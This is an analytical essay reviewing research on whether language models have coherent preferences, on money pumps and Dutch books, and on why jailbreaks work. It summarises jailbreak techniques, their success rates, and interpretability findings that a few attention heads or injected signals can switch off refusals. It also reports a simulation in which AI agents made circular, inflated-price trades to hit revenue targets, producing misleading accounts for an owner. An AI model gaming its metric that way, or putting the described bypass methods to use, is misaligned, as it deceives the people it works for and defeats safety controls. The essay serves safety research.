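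A money pump harms an agent only if someone knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and controls the goods involved. Removing the weakness takes effort that could go into something else, such as a better understanding of financial markets. Bales concludes that full immunity is probably not worth the effort. He allows the weaker claim that AI will come closer to immunity than it otherwise would, especially in situations that it often meets and that carry a serious risk of exploitation.

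AI Impacts also argues for only a weak pressure towards coherence. To reform itself, an agent would have to detect the incoherence, face a large enough chance of loss to make the problem a priority, be motivated by that loss, and be able to change its own preferences. Similar conditions apply to a developer who wants to change the agent. But a developer mainly wants the agent's preferences to match the developer's own, and it's unclear that coherence gives the developer any further reason to change them.

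A jailbreak meets these conditions easily. A single reply reveals it, the attacker may publish that reply, the developer's reputation suffers, and further training can make the refusal more reliable. A preference cycle among the poem, the letter and the sum meets hardly any of them. Finding it requires comparing the model's choices across three pairs, and it doesn't harm a user who asks for a poem and gets one. Suppose one version of a model has a 5% attack success rate and no cycles, while another has a 1% rate and several cycles among harmless tasks. If misuse is the developer's main worry, it has good reason to release the second version.

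Jailbreaks therefore pressure the developer to change the model's refusals, but not its permitted choices. Training on refusals might still change those choices by accident, but the developer would have no incentive to make them more coherent.

### When a model trades for someone else

The incentives are different if a model spends a user's money. A shopping agent that pays to go round the cycle of A, C and B costs its user three cents, and a user who notices may complain or choose another agent. The conditions for a real pump are also easier to meet. A seller can often access the same model its customers use, test it thousands of times and learn where its choices are inconsistent. The seller also writes the product descriptions, and the shopping experiment by Sun and colleagues has shown that a sentence about a treat makes models more likely to buy the premium product.

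In this case, the developer would have a commercial reason to look for cycles among permitted options. But it would still be changing the agent to fit the user's preferences. Grace imagines a user who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, but whose AI then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. An agent that always values red balls more on Tuesdays is coherent. The user has reason to change it anyway, because the two of them together could have done better. The change would make the agent more coherent only to the extent that the user's own preferences were coherent.

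Researchers who run experiments with trading agents also need to check who loses. *CoffeeBench* (2026) is a simulated economy in which language models run coffee businesses. In one test, two roasters each had a revenue target of $20,000. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran the first roaster. On the first day, it proposed that the two buy each other's 30 kg of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 33 times what consumers would pay. Payment wasn't due for 90 days, but the simulation lasted only 30. Each roaster would have recorded $30,000 in revenue and ended up with the same amount of coffee as before. When Astra also ran the second roaster, the two agents did make circular trades at inflated prices. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran it, Claude turned the proposal down because the revenue would have "no real economic substance".

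The coffee went in a circle, as in a money pump, but neither Astra agent lost by the measure it was pursuing. If anyone lost, it was an owner who wanted a profitable business and got misleading accounts. As with a jailbreak, the harm fell on someone other than the agent. Claude's refusal doesn't show that its preferences were more coherent either, because an agent that puts revenue first and one that puts honest accounts first can both have consistent rankings.

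### How much an exploiter could take

A simple count of cycles gives the same weight to a cycle among near-ties as to one among strong preferences. Measuring how much money a trader could extract from each cycle distinguishes them. If an agent would pay at most 5 cents for the first swap, 3 for the second and 1 for the third, a trader can take up to 9 cents a round. An agent whose limits are a tenth as high has the same cycle but can lose only 0.9 cents a round.

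Economists can estimate such losses from ordinary purchases, without running a pump on anyone. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026) opens with an example of a shopper who buys two goods, which we can call apples and pears. In the first week, apples cost $1 and pears $2, and the shopper buys one apple and two pears for $5. In the second week, the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys two apples and one pear, again for $5. Each week, the other week's basket would have cost only $4. A trader who knew the shopper's plans could buy the cheaper basket each week and sell the shopper the one they wanted. After two weeks, the trader would have a profit of $2 and no fruit left over.

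For a longer record, let xᵗ be the basket bought in period t and pᵗ the prices in that period. If σ is some reordering of the purchases, the trader's profit is

MP = Σₜ pᵗ · (xᵗ − x^σ(t)).

The total money pump is the largest profit that any reordering gives. Lanier and colleagues prove that it equals the least the shopper could have overspent across all well-behaved utility functions, and also the least utility, measured in money, that they could have wasted. Earlier, Echenique and colleagues averaged the profit over possible trading cycles, and Smeulders and colleagues took the most profitable single cycle. The total money pump is never smaller than either. It also counts some patterns that pass the usual check for cycles, so a positive figure doesn't always mean the shopper's preferences are cyclic.

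A developer could apply this method to a shopping agent's receipts and get a figure in dollars. A developer could also estimate the dollar cost of a jailbreak, for instance from what a bank loses to forged cheques, but that would measure the bank's loss rather than the model's.

Two September 2026 papers directly measure how exploitable language models are, though they test the models' beliefs rather than their preferences. They use a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss to whoever accepts it. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the probability that a stock's return would fall in various ranges. In one case, the stated probabilities were 40.00% for one range, 38.33% for an adjacent range, and 81.67% for the two combined, although the first two add up to only 78.33%. A trader who bought bets on the two separate ranges and sold an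 equal bet on the combined one would make about 1.1 cents per dollar staked, whatever the stock did.

No betting took place, so these profits are only a measure of incoherence. They averaged about 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase the figure tenfold. A model that scored zero could still have cyclic preferences, since a Dutch book tests only whether probabilities are consistent with each other.

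*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) also measures in money how much a model's answers change with wording. If a model gives a claim a probability of 60% in one format and 40% in another, a trader can sell it a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true for 60 cents, buy the bet back for 40 cents, and keep 20 cents whether or not the claim is true. Dragonevskiy shows how text prediction can produce this inconsistency. If a model learns from two writers who disagree about a claim, and the style of a passage is a clue to who wrote it, the best possible predictor will change its answer with the style, and more data won't fix this.

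Dragonevskiy also trained small models against an adversary that looked for profitable bets. This cut the profit from inconsistent answers to a claim and its negation by a factor of about 100, but half the training runs collapsed into uninformative answers. Adding a training term that rewarded realistic probabilities fixed this. But when a larger model reached near-zero incoherence, it was also almost certain of its answers to most questions. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain of one outcome is perfectly coherent, even if the forecast is wrong. A low exploitability score therefore needs to be checked against accuracy, much as a low attack success rate needs to be checked against over-refusal.

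## What do the two standard explanations of jailbreaks imply about a model's preferences?

What a jailbreak shows about a model's preferences depends on why the jailbreak works. Much of the research starts from two explanations that Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023. The first, competing objectives, is that a jailbreak exploits a conflict between a model's safety training and its training to be helpful or predict text. The second, mismatched generalization, is that a jailbreak uses a kind of input that the model can handle but its safety training didn't cover. Either explanation could be true of a model with or without orderly preferences, so we need further evidence to connect a jailbreak to preferences.

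### The original tests

A model is trained to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and one response can usually satisfy all three objectives. But an attacker can write a prompt for which any refusal would be unlikely text or would break a harmless-looking instruction. The model then has to do badly on one of the objectives, and sometimes that is safety.

Mismatched generalization arises because safety training uses far less data than text prediction does. A model may therefore understand a request in an obscure encoding or format that its safety training didn't cover.

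Wei and colleagues used both ideas to design attacks. They tested 30 ways of presenting a request, including several popular attacks from the internet and the unaltered request as a control. The models were GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the leading models of early 2023, and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. The requests were a curated set of 32 from the companies' own tests and another 317 that GPT-4 generated. The researchers didn't look at the 317 until they had collected their data, so they couldn't have tailored the attacks to them.

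Without an attack, GPT-4 answered 3% of the 32 curated requests and Claude answered none. But for each request, at least one attack succeeded on each model. On the larger set, at least one of the three best attacks succeeded on 96% of requests to GPT-4 and 99% of requests to Claude.

Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger wouldn't by itself fix competing objectives or mismatched generalization. Competing objectives come from what training rewards. Standard safety training penalizes a model for moving too far from the original text predictor, so it has to trade safety against prediction at any size. Mismatched generalization could get worse with size, because larger models acquire more abilities that safety training has to cover. When the researchers encoded their requests, 91% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies were unclear, mostly because it couldn't read the encoding. GPT-4 could read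 it, and gave restricted content in response to 34% of the requests. They concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, and that developers may have to build in human values from the first stage of training.

The low success rates that Anthropic reports for attacks on Claude Opus 5 don't refute this argument, since developers change their safety training as well as the size of their models. Later researchers have mostly kept the two explanations and added to them. In *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025) add a third weakness, lack of robustness, for kinds of harmful request that safety training covers with too few examples. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) found in a small test of one open model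 from OpenAI that combining attacks worked much better than using one alone. They interpret this as support for mismatched generalization.

Wei and colleagues had only indirect evidence for their explanations because they couldn't look inside commercial models. They hoped later researchers would examine the mechanism in models they could inspect, and several teams have since done so.

### Competing objectives: a trade-off or a contradiction?

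The phrase "competing objectives" can describe a coherent agent. Suppose a model values helping with a request at 3 and weighs the resulting harm at 10. Answering is worth 3 − 10 = −7 and refusing is worth 0, so it refuses. If a user shows that the answer would do much more good, raising the benefit to 12, answering is worth 2 and the model complies. The new facts changed its decision without changing its values.

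Peláez-González and colleagues describe competing objectives roughly as a region where replies are both helpful and harmful, and they treat safety training as a search for the best balance between the two. One of their examples is a harmful request disguised as an educational question. If the model treats the request as educational, it may reasonably assign a larger benefit or a smaller harm to answering.

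Now suppose the attacker changes only the format, leaving the benefit at 3 and the harm at 10, and the model goes from refusing to complying. Let the model give weight v to benefit and w to harm, so that answering is worth

3v − 10w.

Refusing the first version requires the net value of complying to be zero or less, and complying with the second requires it to be zero or more. Fixed weights can satisfy both only if that value is exactly zero, so in any other case the model's choices violate invariance.

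Wei and colleagues' ablations, which changed one part of an attack to see whether it mattered, help distinguish a trade-off from a contradiction. GPT-4 gave restricted answers to 22% of the curated requests when an attack specified how the reply should open, and to 6% when the specified opening was neutral. Another attack set style rules that excluded the usual phrases of refusal. It succeeded on 25% of the requests, and on none when the researchers reversed the rules. Neither change altered what a full answer would contain or gave new information about who was asking or why.

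A defender of the model could say that following the style rules has its own value to the user, s. Complying is then worth 3 − 10 + s, which is positive only if s is more than 7. The model would have to value the user's style rules at more than twice the answer. Those preferences are possible, but a model that had them should also give up content to follow style rules when the request is harmless, and a tester could check whether it does.

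The defence is less convincing for the dictated opening, since a model could write the opening and then refuse. Wei and colleagues think models often don't refuse at that point because a refusal rarely follows such an opening in ordinary text. But a sentence's predictability has nothing to do with how much good or harm the answer would do.

The ablations therefore favour the contradiction reading, though on a small scale. On GPT-4, the difference was about 7 of 32 requests against 2 in one comparison, and 8 against none in the other. Neither version of the dictated opening ever worked on Claude.

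Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, found stronger evidence inside two open models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 2.5 7B. They moved a short instruction from one place in the input to another without changing its words, and attack success rose sharply. They then looked for the attention heads responsible, which are small components that carry information between parts of a text. They called heads "safety heads" if disabling them made the attack succeed more often, and "continuation heads" if disabling them made it succeed less often.

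In Llama 2, the attack succeeded on 58% of one set of harmful requests. Multiplying the output of three safety heads by five reduced this to 16%, while doing the same to three continuation heads raised it to 92%. The two groups seem to compete, as the explanation's name suggests. But the balance between them depends on where an instruction sits in the input, which doesn't affect what the answer would do. The competing objectives are things that training rewarded, and we don't need to suppose that the model weighs them as goals.

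### Mismatched generalization: when the model misjudges the harm

A model can also comply because it underestimates the risk. Suppose it again values helping at 3 and the harm at 10, but is unsure whether harm will follow. If it puts the chance of harm at p, answering has an expected value of

3 − 10p.

The model should refuse whenever p, its estimate of the chance of harm, is above 0.3, because answering then has negative value. If it estimates 0.8 when someone asks plainly, answering is worth −5 and it refuses. If unfamiliar wording lowers the estimate to 0.05, answering is worth 2.5 and it complies.

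The values of 3 and 10 stay the same throughout, so the model's preferences are intact and only its recognition of harm has failed. Its two estimates contradict each other if the content is the same, but that is an inconsistency in its beliefs. A preference test that described the outcomes plainly would not detect a problem.

Wei and colleagues' results suggest that a model's failure to recognize harm doesn't fully explain why jailbreaks work, even when they use unusual encodings. GPT-4 gave restricted answers 9% of the time when only the request was encoded, 6% when only the reply had to be encoded, and 34% when both were. If encoding worked only by hiding the harm in the request, encoding the reply as well should have added little. The researchers infer that what the model has already written influences whether it goes on to refuse.

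Claude v1.3 showed a different kind of mismatch. It resisted every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against harmful role play, but it also refused a harmless control request in the same formats. A model that estimated the harm of each request would have answered the harmless one, so Claude seems to have learned to refuse the format.

If refusals can depend on format in this way, safety training can fail to generalize even when the model still recognizes the harm. A model might estimate the chance of harm at 0.8 for both wordings of a request and still comply with the unfamiliar wording, because training never connected that estimate to a refusal in that format. Its behaviour would look the same as if the estimate had fallen to 0.05, but a wrong estimate combined with intact preferences would no longer explain it.

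### Asking the model

The obvious way to tell these cases apart is to give the model the same wording and ask whether the request is harmful. If it answers no, recognition has probably failed. If it answers yes but still complies when asked for the content, the cause is something other than failed recognition.

*SDGO* (2025) reports a large gap between identifying harmful requests and responding to them safely in almost every model it examined. Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model, correctly identified 100% of the harmful requests but responded safely to only 21%. In the most common inconsistency, the model judged a request harmful but still gave a harmful answer.

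Asking a model whether a prompt is harmful may change what it notices. *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (2025) found that a model pays more attention to the harmful parts of a prompt when judging it than when answering it. A correct judgement therefore shows that the model can recognize the harm when prompted to look for it, but doesn't rule out that it failed to recognize the harm while answering. We would also want to know how often the model calls harmless requests harmful.

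Some models write out their reasoning before replying, so a reader can see whether the model considered harm without being asked to. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) examines models that had further training on harmless reasoning tasks. These models sometimes recognize that a request is harmful and then rationalize answering it, which can still be coherent. If the rationalization is that the user probably has a good purpose, the model may have lowered its estimate of the chance of harm from, say, 0.8 to 0.05, and complying would then fit its preferences. To count this as a contradiction, we would need to know that the stated reason didn't affect the decision.

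### Signals of harm and refusal inside the model

Researchers can avoid asking the question by measuring a model's internal state while it processes an ordinary request. The model computes a long list of numbers at each word or piece of a word. Researchers can average these lists over many harmful requests and subtract the average over harmless ones to get a direction that separates the two groups. They can then score a new prompt's harmfulness by how far it lies along that direction.

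*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports such measurements in three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Measured at the end of the user's request, harmful requests that the model answered mostly looked like harmful requests that it refused. Measured slightly later, at the end of the fixed formatting that follows every request, they looked like harmless requests that it answered. The first position therefore seems to carry information about harm, and the second about whether to refuse. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused scored as harmless at the first position and as refused at the second.

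To check that the two signals have different effects, Zhao and colleagues altered them directly while asking the model whether a harmless request could cause harm. Increasing the harm signal changed the answer from no to yes, while increasing the refusal signal generally didn't. Increasing the harm signal also made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, though this effect was much weaker in the other two models.

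They then scored prompts that had successfully jailbroken each model. The table shows the share that still registered as harmful.

| Model | Computer-generated suffixes | Persuasive rewriting | Prompt templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 41.6% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 100% | 75.0% | 53.5% |

Computer-generated suffixes, strings of text optimized to produce compliance, almost never hid the harm. Persuasion hid it in 25% to 58% of the successful cases, depending on the model. Many persuasion jailbreaks, but almost no suffix jailbreaks, are therefore like the example in which the estimate falls to 0.05.

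In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar division among three other attacks, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. Assigning the model a persona suppressed only the refusal signal, rewriting the request suppressed only the harm signal, and disguising the request as computer code suppressed both. Rewriting worked even though the refusal signal was still active, which suggests that neither signal fully controls what the model does.

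Chua and colleagues also tracked the signals during the reply and found that the harm signal returned once the model had begun to write harmful content, strongly for the persona and rewriting attacks and more weakly for the code attack. The models kept writing anyway, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a fooled model has intact preferences. Suppose a model's estimate of the chance of harm is 0.05 when it starts and 0.8 a few sentences later. If it still values the benefit at 3 and the harm at 10, and most of both depend on the rest of the answer, it should stop. Wei and colleagues' account of competing objectives offers a reason why it doesn't. Text prediction strongly favours continuing a reply over abruptly reversing it, so a jailbreak that begins because the model fails to recognise harm can continue after the model has recognised it.

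Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, examined where recognition stops affecting the reply. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic and put both into four role-play templates. Across four open models, the templates lowered average refusal rates from 41.0–99.4% to 0–10.4%. The researchers then compared the internal contrast between the paired requests with and without a template, on a scale where 1 means the contrast is equally strong in both cases and 0 means it is absent with the template.

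In the three models that allowed a full comparison, when the template got the model to stop refusing, the contrast stayed at 0.75 to 0.80 over the words of the request but was only 0.09 to 0.14 just before the reply began. When the model still refused despite the template, the contrast just before the reply was 0.26 to 0.30. Restoring the lost signal brought back refusals, in some settings for every request, although the researchers had used the same requests to work out what to restore. A related edit, which reversed the effect of the fictional scenario, also raised Gemma's refusal rate on harmless requests by 87.4 percentage points. So these edits don't simply reconnect a judgement about harm to the decision to refuse, because reconnecting a working judgement would not have made the model refuse more harmless requests.

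The connection between recognizing harm and refusing may depend on very few components. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) found that attacks on two Llama models suppressed certain early attention heads, while later heads kept responding to the harm. Intervening on eight of the early heads raised compliance with plainly worded harmful requests from 0% to over 95%. If a model can lose its refusal this easily while still registering the harm, the refusal looks more like a guard than the result of ranking outcomes. However, the models are old, and only about 2% to 3% of some 10,000 attack samples were successes the researchers could study.

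These results depend on the harm score being right, and the score can fail to generalize. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a small Qwen model answered nearly all harmful requests under attack. Its average harm score was 0.975 on prompts it answered under attack, 0.966 on prompts it refused without an attack, and 0.055 on harmless prompts. But on unsafe prompts phrased in a different style, the score was only 0.49. Training the detector on more varied examples made it more sensitive, but its false alarm rate on harmless prompts that sounded dangerous rose from 12% to 64%. When an oddly worded jailbreak gets a low harm score, the model may have failed to recognize the harm, or the detector may have failed to pick up that recognition. A high score on a prompt the model answers is clearer evidence that the model recognized the harm and answered anyway.

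The separation also appears in models that fill in all parts of a reply gradually instead of writing from left to right, as most language models do. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) trained a detector on the early state of such replies. Its median score was 0.998 when the model went on to comply with a harmful request and 0.008 when it refused a harmless one. A detector of refusals would have scored the refusals higher. However, a tenth of the harmless requests that the model refused scored above 0.917, so the detector probably also picks up some information about refusal.

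Even a perfect harm score would show only what a model represents. A model can represent that a text is in French without preferring or avoiding French. To show that a model ranks harmful outcomes lower, researchers would need to find that the harm signal also affects its other choices, such as which of two permitted tasks it picks when one carries some risk.

### Do jailbreaks show that a model has the wrong values?

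Writers on AI alignment disagree about whether jailbreaks are a case of *inner misalignment*, where a model learns a different goal from the one its developers intended and the difference shows only in situations unlike training.

Some people argue that a model that can be jailbroken never learned the rule against helping people do serious harm, but something narrower that matched the rule in training. They point out that the rule should be among the easiest to learn, because it is simple, human writing is full of it, and developers have reinforced it for years. A model that had learned it would apply it in any language or format, yet a superficial change can get a model to answer. The model can often tell that the request is harmful and answers it anyway, so on this view ignorance doesn't explain the failure.

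One reply is that a deceived agent can keep its values. A pharmacist who fills a convincing forged prescription may care about drug misuse as much as before. Many jailbreaks rely on a story that would justify answering if it were true, and a model that believes the story may be gullible without having bad values. One could also argue that a story about moral reasons should only work on a model that gives those reasons some weight.

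Zhao and colleagues' results partly support this reply, because persuasion sometimes makes a harmful request register as harmless, as deception should. But the reply can't explain computer-generated suffixes, which contain no justification and leave the harm signal in place. It also doesn't easily explain why the model continues after the harm signal returns partway through its response, since a pharmacist who noticed the forgery while counting the pills would stop.

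Another reply questions whether a model has a single set of values. A language model can write as many different characters. The helpful assistant is the one it plays by default, and some jailbreaks get it to play another. If preferences belong to the characters, the assistant's preferences may be unchanged while another character answers, and a test that includes such attacks doesn't measure any single preference ordering. Critics answer that a usable recipe for poison is just as dangerous whichever character wrote it, and that many jailbreaks don't involve a change of character.

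The persona attack in Chua and colleagues' experiments fits this second reply, because a villain in a story could recognize harm and not mind it. Chowdhury and colleagues' role-play experiments fit it less well. They divided their templates into a persona, a fictional scenario, and instructions about the task. Without a persona, adding the scenario to the instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 percentage points, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. Adding the persona to both raised it by a further 12.4. The persona may have added less because it came last, when there was less room for an increase, and a scenario can suggest a character without naming one. But most of the effect did not require an explicit change of character.

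The persona reading also needs evidence beyond the jailbreak itself. If we can posit a new character whenever a model's answer changes, we can explain any pattern of answers as a cast of characters, each with perfectly coherent preferences. This is the same problem as counting every wording as a new option. A better test would give the model a series of unrelated choices while it plays the role. If it consistently ranked a library, a park and a car park differently from the default assistant, we would have some reason to attribute a second set of preferences to it.

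Current evidence supports the claim, made in the case for inner misalignment, that many models lack a general rule that reliably stops them from helping with harm. But this doesn't show that they have some other goal, because a learned habit of refusing certain kinds of prompt, which fails in unfamiliar formats, would produce the same results.

### What would a repair change?

The different readings make different predictions about what would happen to a model's preferences if its developer fixed a jailbreak.

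If the jailbreak exploited a coherent trade-off, the developer has to change the model's values. Raising the weight on harm from 10 to 15 would make the model refuse the request whose benefit is 12, but it would also affect requests unrelated to the jailbreak. For a request with a benefit of 3, the model's threshold for refusing would fall from a 30% chance of harm to 20%, so it would refuse requests with a 25% chance of harm that it used to answer. A preference test should detect the greater weight on harm, but the model's choices would be no more coherent, since they already were coherent.

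If the jailbreak exploited a contradiction, a successful repair would make the model give the same answer in both formats. The repair could stop format from affecting how the model ranks the two options, which would make its preferences more coherent in at least this respect. It could also add a guard that blocks the answer in the second format but leaves the ranking as unstable as before. The attack success rate would fall equally in both cases, so to tell them apart, a tester would have to check whether the same change of format still affects choices that the guard doesn't cover.

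Fixing a recognition failure should not change the model's preferences. Its estimate for the unfamiliar wording would rise from 0.05 to about 0.8, and it would refuse with its values still at 3 and 10. Its choices in a preference test with plainly described outcomes, such as the 500 used by Mazeika and colleagues, should be the same before and after the fix. If they changed, the fix would have done more than improve recognition.

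If the model detected the harm but didn't act on it, the fix has to link detection to refusal. Chua and colleagues tried this by training models so that the harm and refusal signals occur together, both in the prompt and in the reply. Average attack success fell to a little over a fifth of its original level on the two main models. If such a fix works as intended, the model should refuse more reliably when it detects harm, but the method gives no reason to expect a change in how it ranks permitted outcomes.

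On the persona reading, the repair would make the default assistant harder to displace without changing its preferences or those of the other characters, which would appear less often. A preference test that combined answers from many contexts could still show more coherence, because the same character would be giving more of the answers.

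## How coherent are models' preferences when tested directly?

Researchers can check predictions about how a repair would change a model's preferences only if they can measure those preferences reliably. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 have tried, and their results seem to conflict. One found preference cycles less than 1% of the time in the largest models. Another found that OpenAI's 2026 model GPT-5.4 failed a consistency check more than half the time when it answered without reasoning first. Most of the conflict comes from differences between the tests. Models seem to have a rough ordering of outcomes, but it becomes unreliable when two options are close or when their presentation changes.

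### One ranking with noise

In the account that Mazeika and colleagues fit, the model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility on that occasion. The earlier library example set the noise in every comparison to 1, but in the full version each outcome o has its own variance σ²(o), which measures how widely its utility spreads around the average μ(o). Economists call this kind of account a random utility model. If the utilities vary independently and follow a bell curve, the probability of choosing x over y is

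P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. Suppose the library's average is 1 point above the park's and both variances are 0.5. The fraction is then 1, and the model chooses the library 84% of the time. If the park's variance were 3.5, the fraction would be 0.5 and the figure would fall to 69%, although the averages hadn't moved.

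Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to test in full. The researchers began with a random selection, then added pairs that looked close or involved outcomes they had rarely tested. They asked the model each question ten times, fitted utilities to some of the answers, and checked how well those utilities predicted the rest. Accuracy rose with scale across the 18 open and 5 commercial models, all from 2024 or earlier. Cyclic preferences became rarer, and the value models placed on a lottery came closer to the average value of its outcomes. This held even when the model had to supply the probabilities itself, as when it compared a Democrat winning the 2028 US election with wins by particular candidates. In larger models, the researchers could also predict the utilities fairly well from the model's internal state.

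When a model habitually picks whichever option comes first, averaging over both orders scores the pair as a 50–50 tie. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is correct, because models express indifference this way when forced to choose. GPT-4o always picked the first option when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it reliably took the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Averaging over both orders also made the utilities fit better across many models, as expected if the habit reflects indifference.

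But the three sums in the example are too far apart to show whether GPT-4o was indifferent or had a gap in its preferences. If it was indifferent at $3,000, it should take the money at $3,100, but if it had a gap, it might still pick whichever option came first at $5,000.

The researchers also checked whether utilities stayed consistent when they changed the language, spelling, question wording or option labels, or added a long stretch of unrelated programming text. The utilities from different versions correlated strongly, but the researchers ran these checks only on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The correlation could also be strong despite many reversals between outcomes with similar utilities. The 500 outcomes include receiving a kayak and an asteroid devastating the Earth, and a model that keeps such extremes apart in every version will produce a high correlation even if it often reverses its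 choice between a kayak and a horse.

### Improving one option step by step

A more demanding test is to improve one option slightly and see whether the model's choices change. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran this test in *Incoherent Values?* on outcomes from the same collection. They turned each outcome into a ladder of seven statements, with the original in the middle between three less desirable versions and three more desirable ones. For the empty plot of land, a ladder might run from a cramped library with outdated books to a superb library.

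Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote the ladders, and people reviewed them. GPT-5.5 then audited 146 of them, and 100 passed. A ladder passed only if GPT-5.5 agreed with its order in at least 95% of direct comparisons, restored the full order from a shuffled list, and found no strong evidence that most steps changed something besides the intended property.

The researchers compared each step with 30 fixed statements, asking 20 times per pair, ten in each order. Each combination of a ladder and a fixed statement gives a curve of seven win rates, p₁ to p₇, so each model produces 3,000 curves. If the model prefers every step to the one below, its win rate against the same fixed statement should never fall:

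p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇.

The monotonicity score is the share of curves that meet this condition. A curve of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% passes, but the whole curve would fail if the fifth figure were 45%.

Ajayi and colleagues tested the three sizes of GPT-5.4, each with reasoning off and on. The table also gives the share of curves with a statistically significant upward trend.

| Model | Monotonicity, reasoning off | Monotonicity, reasoning on | Upward trend, reasoning off | Upward trend, reasoning on |
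|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |

Reasoning raised monotonicity at every size of GPT-5.4, and nano with reasoning did better than the full model without it. But reasoning lowered the score of GLM-4.5, an open model, from 79.5% to 70.7%. Larger models didn't always score higher. GPT-5.4 mini beat the full model both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 with no reasoning mode, scored 60.0%, slightly above the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, may make preferences more coherent, but they haven't tested this.

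The models mostly agreed with the order of the ladders. When they compared two steps of a ladder directly, they chose the higher one between 90.8% and 99.4% of the time, and GPT-5.4 without reasoning did so 99.0% of the time. Its failures are therefore conflicts among its own choices, not disagreements with the ladders. For example, it prefers step 5 to step 4 but picks step 5 less often than step 4 when each is compared with some third statement.

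Monotonicity scores still need careful interpretation, because a flat curve counts as monotonic. If a model prefers the end of a war to every version of the library, the library's win rate is zero for all seven versions and so never falls. That preference isn't incoherent, but the curve barely tests coherence. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest monotonicity score (80.1%) and also the smallest share of curves with a significant upward trend (58.0%). In the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning raised monotonicity but made upward trends less common, so part of the improvement may come from flatter curves.

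The researchers also switched off the randomness in the models' word choice. A model then gives nearly the same answer each time it gets the same question, so a 51% leaning looks like a 100% preference, and a shift from 51% to 49% can drop the win rate from 100% to zero. Ajayi and colleagues interpret win rates near 0 or 100% as decisive commitments, but under this setup they could reflect either strong or slight preferences. Many of the failures could therefore be near-ties. The broad pattern was usually orderly, in that the best-fitting curve without reversals explained 93% of the variation on average.

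Results also varied by topic. With reasoning on, the average monotonicity score was 89% for outcomes about life and species and 39% for those about personal freedom. The researchers suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training data. That is plausible, but the comparison uses only four ladders on the first topic and three on the second.

### Strong stochastic transitivity

The ladder test resembles a more general condition on noisy choices, called strong stochastic transitivity. It says that if a model chooses a over b at least half the time, and b over c at least half the time, then

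P(a over c) ≥ max( P(a over b), P(b over c) ).

Suppose a model chooses the library over the park 70% of the time and the park over the car park 80% of the time. It should then choose the library over the car park at least 80% of the time. If it does so only 65% of the time, its preferences don't form a cycle, because it still chooses the library more often than not, but that rate is 15 percentage points too low.

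Noise around one ranking can't produce such a shortfall if it affects every comparison equally. The gap in preference between the library and the car park is the sum of the gaps between the library and the park and between the park and the car park, so it is at least as large as either. With equal noise, a larger gap can't give a lower win rate, whatever the exact relation between gap and win rate.

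Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for incoherent preferences in seven open models. The models did four tasks with 50 items each: choosing the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, and which of two people to sacrifice to a runaway car. The researchers worded the questions in four ways, presented the options in both orders, and labelled them with random letters.

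Even a model with one noisy ranking will show some shortfalls by chance in a finite sample. To estimate how large these would be, the researchers ordered the items by average win rate, fitted a curve in which a larger gap between two items never gives a lower win rate, and simulated 1,000 data sets from that curve. The real average shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly all cases. Mixing wordings or orders might have caused this, so they repeated the test for each of the eight combinations of wording and order, and every result remained significant at the 5% level.

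All of the separate tests reject a single ranking, but the violations vary enormously in size. The typical excess over the simulations was 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas and 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. The error in using a single ranking for Qwen's city populations would rarely matter, but even a tiny departure becomes statistically significant with enough repeated comparisons.

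Random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity only if the noise is the same for every item, though Chawla and colleagues say that all of them satisfy it. Mazeika and colleagues allow each outcome its own variance. Suppose the library, park and car park have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with variances of 0.125, 0.125 and 3.875. By the formula above, the model chooses the library over the park 98% of the time, the park over the car park 69%, and the library over the car park 84%. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the last figure to be at least 98%. The choices violate it, even though they come from one ranking, because the model's valuation of the car park varies so much.

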